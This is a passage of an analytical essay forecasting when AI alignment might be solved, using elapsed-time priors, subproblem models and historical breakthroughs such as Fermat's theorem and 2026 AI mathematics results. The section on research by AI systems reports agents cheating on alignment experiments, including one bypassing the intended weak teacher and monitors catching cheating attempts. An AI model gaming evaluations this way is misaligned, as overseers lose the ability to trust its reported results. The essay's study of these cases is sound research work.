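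There is some reason to think they are. A field that doubles every four years consists largely of newcomers, and about 45 of the 70 organisations on the 2025 list were founded in 2022 or later. But newcomers bring experience from machine learning, and many of the earliest alignment researchers couldn't run experiments because suitable AI systems didn't exist.

What the new people work on also matters. The largest categories of staff on the 2025 list are miscellaneous technical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems with which MIRI began, has only 18 of the 645 listed staff. Ten of those were at MIRI, whose technical research team closed in 2024. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can be aligned only through agent foundations should count that small group,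 which has recently shrunk, and not apply the running example's 20% growth.

Davidson notes that his three definitions also omit the fact that a surge in AI researchers is partly evidence that AI research is going well, since success attracts people. A surge in alignment researchers is weaker evidence of progress, because people join the field in response to AI systems becoming more powerful and would do so even if alignment had made no progress.

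### Research done by AI systems

A headcount leaves out work done by AI systems, which has become a real part of alignment research in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

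Only some of the gains carried over to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the agents had not seen, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The second-best method made coding results worse.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs, and submitted the trained models to a separate evaluator, which disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers measured how much of the gap between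 the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

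This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The size of the lead also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and that the human proposals closed 20% on average, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

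Agent-hours could add a lot to a count of effort because they cost much less than human hours. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At the April experiment's $22 an hour, which includes the cost of training models, $150 buys nearly seven hours of agent time. If funders spent as much on agents in 2027 as on the 864 human researchers that 20% growth implies, they would get about 5,900 agent-years, more than the 4,300 researcher-years people will have worked by the end of 2026. If each agent-hour counted as a human hour, 2027 would be worth 22 typical years instead of four. At 1/300, the chance of a solution in that year would rise from 1.0% to 5.2%.

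Agent-hours shouldn't count as human hours, partly because agents duplicate work. When Anthropic ran the April experiment without giving the agents different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to reduce flattery used one published technique, training the model on its own non-flattering answers. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of the agents' ideas and their scores, so this repetition did less harm than it might have. Repeating one good technique with small changes works when the target is a benchmark score, but it is less likely to help with a problem for which nobody has a good technique yet.

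People also have to check the results. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher that the experiment was meant to test. In August, a monitor that was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. If so, only an idea that somebody has checked properly should count as a trial, and the number of trials will grow much more slowly than agent-hours.

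The August experiment also covered only behaviours with existing benchmarks, and the agents succeeded by raising scores on them. Work of this kind should shorten the wait for models that pass today's tests. Late in the study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through little of the company's usual alignment training. They closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. A forecaster estimating when models will pass today's tests therefore has good reason to go above the figures based on headcount. No benchmark can show whether a method works on a superintelligence, so a forecast for that problem should give agent-hours much less weight, and the 9.5% needs little adjustment for them.

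## Combining priors over many alignment subproblems

Research by AI agents may speed up some parts of alignment much more than others, so a forecaster might give each part its own prior and combine the priors. Alignment may require solving at least four parts: specifying the right goals, getting a model to adopt them, checking that it has, and keeping all this true as systems improve.

### Which parts, and how old they are

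Each part has its own start date. The table gives an early statement of each and counts failures from the following year.

| Part | Early statement | Failed years to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the goals | Wiener, 1960 | 66 |
| Keeping them as systems improve | Yudkowsky, 2001 | 25 |
| Getting a system to adopt them | Bostrom, 2014 | 12 |
| Checking a system that people can rarely supervise | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 10 |

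The number of subproblems depends partly on who draws up the list. Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems into three groups by cause: the designers chose the wrong objective (side effects and reward hacking), the right objective was impractical to check often (oversight), or something went wrong during learning (safe exploration and distributional shift). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised that list five years later, keeping problems that were still open and adding new ones, such as capabilities that emerge unexpectedly in very large models. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) covers AI's effects on society more broadly.

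### When every part is necessary

Davidson tried this approach for AGI in his conjunctive model. He compares it to forecasting when people will have found a unified theory of physics, put someone on Mars and built a tower more than a kilometre tall. These goals have little to do with one another, so a forecaster can estimate the chance of achieving each by a given date and multiply the three probabilities. AGI might similarly require separate successes in automating driving, teaching and consulting.

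Adding parts makes the whole problem harder unless each part becomes easier. Davidson therefore fixes the chance of finishing everything in the first century at 25%, however many parts there are. This gives a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single problem and about 1/60 for each of three parts. The table shows the chance of finishing in a given year if the work is unfinished at the start of that year.

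| Year of work | One problem at 1/300 | Three parts at 1/60 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| 27 | 0.31% | 0.24% |
| 50 | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.29% |

If the problem has three parts, the chance of solving it in a given year starts close to zero because researchers would have to finish all three that year. The chance rises as it becomes likely that they have finished some parts, then falls slowly as continued failure suggests that the remaining parts are hard.

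Davidson's conjunctive models give higher probabilities than the simple one only after 25 to 50 years of work. Dividing AGI into two parts therefore raises his forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. Alignment is a younger problem, so dividing it into three parts lowers the forecast for 2027 to 2036 from 3.0% to 2.7%, and dividing it into ten lowers it to about 2%.

### What the forecaster knows about each part

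These figures are for a forecaster who knows only that the whole problem is unfinished. Suppose instead that alignment has three independent parts, and that each has a first-trial probability of 1/20 and has been worked on for 26 years. A part known to be open has a 10/55, or 18%, chance of being solved from 2027 to 2036.

Judged at the outset, the chance that researchers would finish all three parts by the end of 2026 was (26/45)³, or 19.3%, and the chance that they would finish by the end of 2036 was (36/55)³, or 28.0%. Since alignment is still unsolved, the forecast for the next ten years is (28.0 − 19.3)/(100 − 19.3), or 10.8%. If the forecaster also knows that all three parts are still open, the forecast falls to (10/55)³, or 0.6%.

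The 10.8% is an average over three possible situations.

| Parts still open at the end of 2026 | Probability, if at least one is open | Chance of finishing in 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 52% | 18.2% |
| Two | 38% | 3.3% |
| Three | 9% | 0.6% |

The forecast is 18% for a problem with one part and 10.8% for a problem with three. Almost nine-tenths of the 10.8% comes from the possibility that only one part is left. Learning that all three are open lowers the forecast to about 0.6%. If a problem had a hundred parts and researchers had finished 99 of them, the forecast would be 18%, the same as for a one-part problem.

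Davidson shows the same effect for AGI with a first-trial probability of 1/2 for each part. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part is unsolved, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. The 0.8% is the same whether the problem began with three parts or a thousand, because the calculation assumes the parts are independent, so solving the other 997 is no evidence that the last three are easier. He put this calculation in an appendix because his method avoids judgments about how much of the work is done.

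People have made such judgments about alignment. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. It also says that researchers haven't fully solved adversarial robustness, the problem of keeping a model's behaviour steady against inputs designed to break it. Someone who accepts these assessments will doubt that only one part is left and should put the probability below 10.8%. They need not go as low as 0.6%, which assumes the parts are independent.

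### Steps that must come in order

Researchers may have to solve some subproblems before others. For example, nobody can check whether a model has adopted the right goals until somebody has specified them. In Davidson's sequential model, researchers finish the steps one after another, at most one per trial. The yearly chance of finishing the last step stays low for longer than in the conjunctive model and then rises by more. With ten steps, it takes about 50 years to exceed the yearly chance in the simple model.

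When the forecaster knows only that the work is unfinished, requiring the three parts above to be solved in order lowers the forecast from 10.8% to 6.7%. If nobody has finished even the first step, the forecast is 0.4%, slightly below the 0.6% for three open parts that researchers can tackle in any order. These last two forecasts are close because nobody has been able to attempt the later steps, so the 26 failed years count only against the first.

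### Parts that affect one another

A forecaster who assumes the parts are independent can't infer from two of them being easy that the third probably is too. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, but notes that it only has to hold roughly for two of the parts that make up AGI.

Suppose instead that the three parts have the same unknown chance of being solved each year. Success or failure on one then changes the estimate for the others.

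| What the forecaster knows after 26 years | Independent parts | Equally difficult parts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part is open | 10.8% | 15.2% |
| Two are solved and one is open | 18.2% | 35.0% |
| All three are open | 0.6% | 0.4% |

If the subproblems share a difficulty, the forecast rises when some of them have been solved. If none has been solved, the forecast drops, because the forecaster has in effect seen 78 failures on problems of one kind.

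The parts might also depend on a single missing idea. For example, a way to read a model's goals directly from its internal workings might help people instil the goals, check them and track them from one model to the next. Suppose the forecaster initially gives a 10% chance that one insight would solve all three parts, and a 90% chance that they are independent. All three parts are much more likely to stay open for twenty-six years if there is one obstacle (42%) than if there are three separate ones (8%). The weight on a single obstacle therefore rises from 10% to 38%, and the forecast is 7.4% instead of the 0.6% that independence would give. A forecaster who gets a tiny number by multiplying should first consider whether the parts have all stayed open for the same reason.

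Progress on one part can also set back another. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and AI that doesn't pursue goals that would lead it to seize control. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first aim and may serve the second. People worried about the third may object, because a more competent model could be better at deceiving its overseers. If solving alignment means achieving all three, multiplying their separate probabilities overestimates the chance of success.

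### When any one of several routes would do

Parts that are alternatives have the opposite effect, a case Davidson left for future work. If any of three independent approaches would solve alignment, and each has the same first-trial probability of 1/20 and 26 failed years, the chance that at least one succeeds in 2027 to 2036 is 1 − (45/55)³, or 45%. All three must still be unfinished, because one success would already have solved the problem.

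That forecaster would also have given a 92% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, so the failure to find one is a reason to doubt the assumptions. Suppose they had started with even odds that the three routes were independent or that all three depended on solving the same obstacle. The 26 failures would raise the probability of a shared obstacle to 85% and lower the forecast to 22%.

Some evidence suggests that the routes share obstacles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to apply to current models and have almost the same weaknesses: training on people's ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three could fail, for example, if judging an answer is not much easier than producing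 it, or if a model learns to deceive early in its development. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model's good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It covers how techniques fail in use, not how long researchers take to find them, so it can't supply first-trial probabilities. It does suggest counting the three cheap techniques as roughly one route. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which could expose deception. Representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a model, is vulnerable to early deception but avoids several of debate's weaknesses.

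A solution could also combine several imperfect techniques. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, the ten would be no better than one. Someone who expects alignment to be solved this way should therefore count finding safeguards with different weaknesses as one of the necessary subproblems.

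### Splitting a problem ever more finely

A forecaster can get almost any answer by changing how alignment is divided into parts, without learning anything new about alignment. Suppose each part has a first-trial probability of 1/20 and 26 failed years. If there are ten independent parts, all necessary and all known to be open, the chance of finishing all ten by 2036 is 1 in 25 million. If there are instead ten independent routes, any of which would be enough, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 87%.

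Davidson first fixes the chance of solving the whole problem, which removes much of this freedom. That is why ten parts gave about 2% earlier, not far from the 3.0% for one. But the result still depends on the period over which he fixes it. At 1/300, the chance of success is 25% in the first century and 63% in the first 500 years. If a forecaster matches ten parts to the 63% instead of the 25%, the forecast for 2027 to 2036 falls to 0.5%. Davidson notes that a hundred parts and a similarly long period could justify a very low forecast for AGI. He thinks confidence in that view would be unreasonable, but he gives it some weight by raising the probability that AGI is impossible.

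Fixing the overall chance also doesn't prevent a low estimate if someone then declares every part open. Three parts at 1/60, all known to be open, have about a 0.1% chance of all being finished in 2027 to 2036.

A forecaster should therefore split off a part of the problem only if learning that it had been solved would not change the forecast for the other parts. Getting a model to adopt a goal and checking whether it has done so probably don't meet this condition, because a reliable check would let researchers try many training methods and keep whichever one passed.

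If alignment had ten independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/20, we would expect researchers to have solved about six by the end of 2026. The chance that they would have solved none is about 1 in 5,600. Anyone who lists ten open parts must therefore give them lower first-trial probabilities, treat them as dependent, or check whether the list leaves out parts that researchers have already solved.

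### Counting solved subproblems

Adding the chances of solving each part, instead of multiplying them, gives the expected number of parts that researchers will solve. This sum is the same whether or not the parts are independent. People can also compare it with the number of parts actually solved long before anyone solves the whole problem, as Sempere plans to do with his conjectures.

The 2016 list has a ten-year record. Nobody seems to claim that any of its five problems is completely solved, so the table assumes that all five are open at the end of 2026. The chance of no solutions also assumes that the problems are independent.

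| First-trial probability for each | Expected solutions, 2017 to 2026 | Chance of none in that period | Expected solutions, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 1.7 | 12% | 1.3 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.4 |
| 1/300 | 0.2 | 85% | 0.2 |

If the five subproblems are independent, a decade without a solution to any of them is about seven times as likely at 1/300 as at 1/20. But if one shared obstacle blocks all five, the chance of no solutions is 66% at 1/20 and 97% at 1/300, so the record is only weak evidence for 1/300 over 1/20.

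If the problems are independent, the chance that researchers solve at least two of the five by the end of 2036 is 38% at 1/20 and less than 1% at 1/300. Two solutions by then would be strong evidence against 1/300, unless they came from a single insight.

The count is only useful if the list stays fixed, because a revised list such as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* leaves out problems that researchers have already solved. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) could serve as a fresh list if somebody fixed its contents now and wrote down what would count as a solution to each problem. Jha and colleagues warn against confusing a high-level ideal with its experimental proxies. A forecaster who counts a problem as solved when models pass its benchmark will record more successes than one who waits for a method that works outside the benchmark,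 and will need a higher first-trial probability to match that higher count.

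## Old problems solved suddenly by new methods

Counting solved subproblems works best when researchers solve them at a fairly steady pace. Sometimes, though, a new method settles a problem that has been open for centuries, or hundreds of problems within a few weeks. An elapsed-time prior gives such an event a low probability up to the year it happens, so people cite these events as evidence that a long record of failure says little about when a problem will be solved. Whether the events support that conclusion depends on how the solutions came about.

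### Fermat's last theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He said he had a proof, but that the margin was too small to hold it. Mathematicians spent the next three centuries proving the statement for particular exponents, and by 1993 computers had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million. Confirming individual exponents could never prove the full statement, because there are infinitely many of them.

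The method that worked came from another part of mathematics. In the mid-1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample to Fermat's statement would produce a very strange elliptic curve (the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation). Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that such a curve would violate the modularity conjecture, a claim from the 1950s that every elliptic curve corresponds to a highly symmetrical function. Proving enough of the conjecture would therefore prove Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles started work on the conjecture at once, mostly in secret. He announced a proof in June 1993, but a reviewer found a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994.

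At the end of 1993, after 356 years without a proof of Fermat's last theorem, Laplace's rule gave a 0.28% chance of one in 1994. Ribet's theorem suggested that this might be too low, because very few of the earlier failures had been attempts to prove the theorem through the modularity conjecture. But many specialists thought that conjecture was out of reach. At the end of 1986, a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/100 would have given Fermat's last theorem a 2.2% chance of being proved within ten years. Ignoring every failure before Ribet's theorem would have raised this only to 9.2%. Wiles completed the proof eight years later, in 1994.

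### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1972, Christian Anfinsen shared a Nobel Prize for work showing that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. Biologists then wanted to predict the shape from the sequence, because measuring a shape in the laboratory could take years.

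From 1994, researchers tested their methods every two years in a competition called CASP, where they predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and about 90 was comparable with an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below until 2016. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 over all the proteins. The organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins, although predicting how proteins move and fold remained difficult.

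The 2018 result was a clearer sign of an approaching solution than Ribet's theorem, because the score had risen by about half in two years. An elapsed-time prior ignores scores, so Laplace's rule, counting from 1972, would have given the same 2.0% chance of a solution in 2020 however low the 2018 scores had been.

The prior also used the 47 failed years only to lower the estimated chance of a solution. But during those years laboratories measured and published most of the roughly 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold 2 needed for training. Alignment's 26 years of failure have produced tests, datasets and definitions, which could be similarly useful to a new method.

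### Open mathematical problems in 2026

The warnings in mathematics were mixed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of open problems, said that high-school mathematics had still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, but that they would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) called this the tipping point, but said the result didn't necessarily mean AI would make important advances in research. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that eleven mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems in February 2026, and none came close to solving them all. The magazine's *Is AI on the precipice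 of revolutionizing math?* said AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems.

An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and further results followed in July and August. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found a case in which the equations do break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

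On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One manuscript proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lists of solved conjectures can now include the hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

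The table gives the state of the main claims in early December 2026.

| Claim | Announced | What outsiders had established |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code supports the result, but doesn't match the written proof |
| 372 open problems, fully or partly solved (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean code for a minority; at least three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 repaired |
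| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically (OpenAI) | 26 October | Nothing, because OpenAI had not released the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Proof certified, though no person fully understood it |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nothing confirmed; the proof depends on an unreleased numerical certificate |
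| Valiant's conjecture on the limits of computation (Anthropic and OpenAI, separately) | 23 November | Anthropic said that no mathematician had checked its proof |

A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the mismatch in the first row when it compared OpenAI's code with its paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled". The institute offers a $1 million prize for it and another for the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

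By 30 November, the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs, according to a count by the website MLQ.ai that Леви cites in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

### What a constant hazard rate predicts

The table shows the probability, under elapsed-time priors, that each problem would be solved in the year it actually was. For Navier–Stokes, the count starts after Jean Leray's 1934 paper.

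| Problem | Year solved | Failed years before that | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | 1994 | 356 | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Protein structure prediction | 2020 | 47 | 2.0% | 0.29% |
| Navier–Stokes | 2026 | 91 | 1.1% | 0.26% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 166 | 0.60% | 0.21% |

A prior isn't wrong just because it gave a low probability to the year in which a problem was solved. If a problem has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, its chance of being solved stays at 1% each year and doesn't rise as the solution approaches. Among a hundred such problems, researchers will solve about one a year, and each solution will surprise the people who follow that problem. A forecaster who gave Fermat's last theorem a 0.28% chance of being solved in 1994 would have been wrong only if problems with such forecasts were solved much more often than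 0.28% of the time.

Four famous solutions can't test this, because of survivorship bias. A test needs a list of problems that somebody drew up before knowing which would be solved, as Sempere did. The 2026 results include two partial substitutes.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. At the rate of 0.6% a year that Bergal found for notable conjectures, mathematicians would be expected to solve about 24 of them in a year. OpenAI claims full solutions to about 234 (63% of 372), which its agents found within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The same article counts only 127 problems with Lean code, while Leech and colleagues, a few days later, put the share at 42%, or about 156. They add that nobody had yet confirmed that the coded statements match the original problems. Some of the results cover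 only special cases. Even so, it's hard to reduce the total to anything near 24.

One weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI chose the problems and may have favoured ones that suited its model. It also hasn't released a list of the problems its model failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises a more general complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and not failures, and that outsiders often don't know how many attempts the companies made, how much they spent or how much people helped the model.

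Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark avoids most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems open on his website, based on their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems tried to settle each one in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

At 0.6% a year, we should expect 0.4 solutions among 68 problems in a year, and the chance of two or more is about 6%. Two solutions from a single test are therefore some evidence of a higher hazard rate, but they would not be surprising if the usual rate for Erdős problems were 2% a year. The set is also harder than a random sample, because AI systems had already solved several Erdős problems by August 2026 and left the harder ones open.

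Together, the results are much more likely to reflect a real change in the hazard rate than a run of luck. The best evidence for this is the number of problems solved at about the same time, and the fame of the Riemann hypothesis adds little.

### A jump in the running example

Suppose alignment has a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 26 failed years. The chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 is then 7.4%. A forecaster who thinks AI has completely changed research might decide that failures before 2027 no longer count, which would raise the chance to 10/109, or 9.2%.

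Restarting the clock has little effect because the 26 failures had lowered the estimate for the next year only from 1/100 to 1/126. To raise the forecast much further, the forecaster also has to believe that the new method makes the problem easier than it looked in 2000. If the method raises the first-trial probability to 1/20, the chance of a solution within ten years becomes 10/29, or 34%.

Nobody knows whether such a method has arrived for alignment. A forecaster who gives this a 30% chance should combine the two forecasts:

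0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 7.4% ≈ 16%.

The table shows how the answer depends on both guesses.

| Chance that a suitable method has arrived | New first-trial probability 1/50 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 27% |
| 50% | 12% | 21% | 39% |

More waiting would only slowly show whether the first guess is right. If alignment is still unsolved at the end of 2031, the forecaster who began with 30% and 1/20 should lower the 30% only to 26%, because even a suitable method would have had a 79% chance of going five years without success. The forecaster will learn more from whether the method solves other problems that resemble alignment.

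Forecasters can also count new methods twice. Lists of settled conjectures include some that were solved with a method from another field, as Fermat's last theorem was, so base rates from these lists already allow for such methods. If each year brings a 1% chance of a method that solves the problem at once, the hazard rate is a constant 1% a year, and a forecaster who uses that rate has no reason to add anything for future breakthroughs. An adjustment is justified only if today's method is unusual compared with those of the period the list covers. The number of problems solved in 2026 suggests that today's method is unusual in mathematics.

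### Problems that new tools did not solve

The Riemann hypothesis shows that a new tool can disappoint. It says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Alan Turing used an early electronic computer to test it in 1950, which could have seemed a reason to restart the clock, since nobody had been able to check the hypothesis on such a scale before. By 2021, computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts, but infinitely many remained, and the calculations never led to a proof. A forecaster who restarted the clock in 1950 with a first-trial probability of 1/20 would have given an 80% chance of a proof by the end of 2025.

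Several generations of better tools have not solved the problem of fusion power. The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could release energy by fusing atoms, and physicists have since had better reactors, stronger magnets, powerful lasers and vastly more computing power, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. P versus NP also remains unsolved despite computers and the AI results of 2026.

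AI systems also failed on most of the mathematical problems they were given. About 3,600 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model do not appear among its 372 results, and GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 in Adamczewski and Bloom's set. These failures are weaker evidence than 75 years of computing, because OpenAI's model used about three hours of ordinary computing time per solution on average, and a longer attempt might have solved more. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%.

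These figures give a rough check on the 30% in the example above. The new method fully solved about 6% of the problems on one list, if OpenAI's claims hold up, and 45% by the company's earlier figure. Thirty per cent is therefore a defensible guess for an open mathematics problem if people plan to spend much more than three hours of computing time on it. Alignment differs from those problems in a way that should lower the estimate.

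### Answers that nobody can check

AI systems can search for a proof by trying many bad ideas. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but the proof checker Lean accepts only valid ones. A failed attempt only wastes some computing time.

An imperfect check changes this a lot. Suppose that one in 10,000 proposed solutions is right. If the check never accepts a wrong one, the first proposal to pass is the solution. If it accepts one wrong proposal in a thousand, then 10,000 proposals will produce about ten wrong answers that pass and one right one, so a passing answer has a 9% chance of being right. Running a hundred times as many agents produces a hundred times as many passing answers, but the share of right ones stays at 9%. To raise it to 90%, the check would have to accept only about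 one wrong proposal in 90,000.

The certification of the Riemann proof shows that a good check needs people as well as software. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Software did most of the work on the last three within a day. Only people could confirm the first, and experts had already vetted the statement carefully because it was part of Lean's library.

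Even in mathematics, people can make mistakes when translating a problem into a form that a computer can check. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. Some of the agents' proofs passed the check in Lean but left the original problems open, because the problems had been translated wrongly.

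Alignment researchers have benchmarks rather than an agreed statement of the problem to check solutions against, and the Claude agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments sometimes tried to cheat.

Protein structure lies between the two cases. CASP compared AlphaFold's predictions with measurements that the entrants hadn't seen, but there is no formal proof that the predictions are right. Researchers can check current AI models similarly, by testing them in new situations. Such tests may be neither reliable nor safe when a system is more capable than its overseers.

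*If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece in Defector, argues that physics is partly protected from AI because only experiments can decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. It describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the units of text that models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt is weak evidence about how long that problem will last, but the argument about experiments applies even more strongly to alignment, where the decisive experiment may be dangerous.

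Another argument against carrying the results over is that AI systems can prove things but can't ask the right questions. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician makes this case using compressed sensing, a technique that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. He thinks current AI would probably not have invented it alone. This is a weaker reason for doubt than the lack of a check, because claims about what AI can't do in mathematics held up poorly in 2026. Revue21's *Maths et IA* describes a dystopian short story, published in September by a mathematician at Brown University, in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled in 2035. Alpöge announced his proof two months after the story appeared. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used to prove Valiant's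 conjecture.

Some parts of alignment have answers that people can check. The Alignment Research Center's mathematical work could benefit directly from better theorem-proving, once its researchers have stated precisely what they want to prove. A forecaster could reasonably use 1/20 for such a subproblem and keep 1/100 for the whole. But a theorem about AI systems helps only if its assumptions are true of the systems people build, and Lean can't check that.

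People also stop searching when they accept a wrong answer. Suppose the new method gives the 34% chance of an accepted solution by 2036, but half of such solutions would be wrong and nobody would find out in time. The chance of a correct solution through the new method falls to 17%. With a 30% chance that the method has arrived, the combined forecast falls from 16% to about 10%, not much above the forecaster's original 7.4%.

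## Allowing for problems that cannot be solved

Almost every forecast so far has assumed that researchers will eventually solve alignment if they keep trying. But some problems could not have been solved by any number of trials.

### Problems that had no solution

Greek geometers were trying to square the circle by the fifth century BC. This means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposed constructions, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible. At the end of 1881, after about 2,330 years without success, Laplace's rule would still have given a 4% chance that somebody would find a construction within a century.

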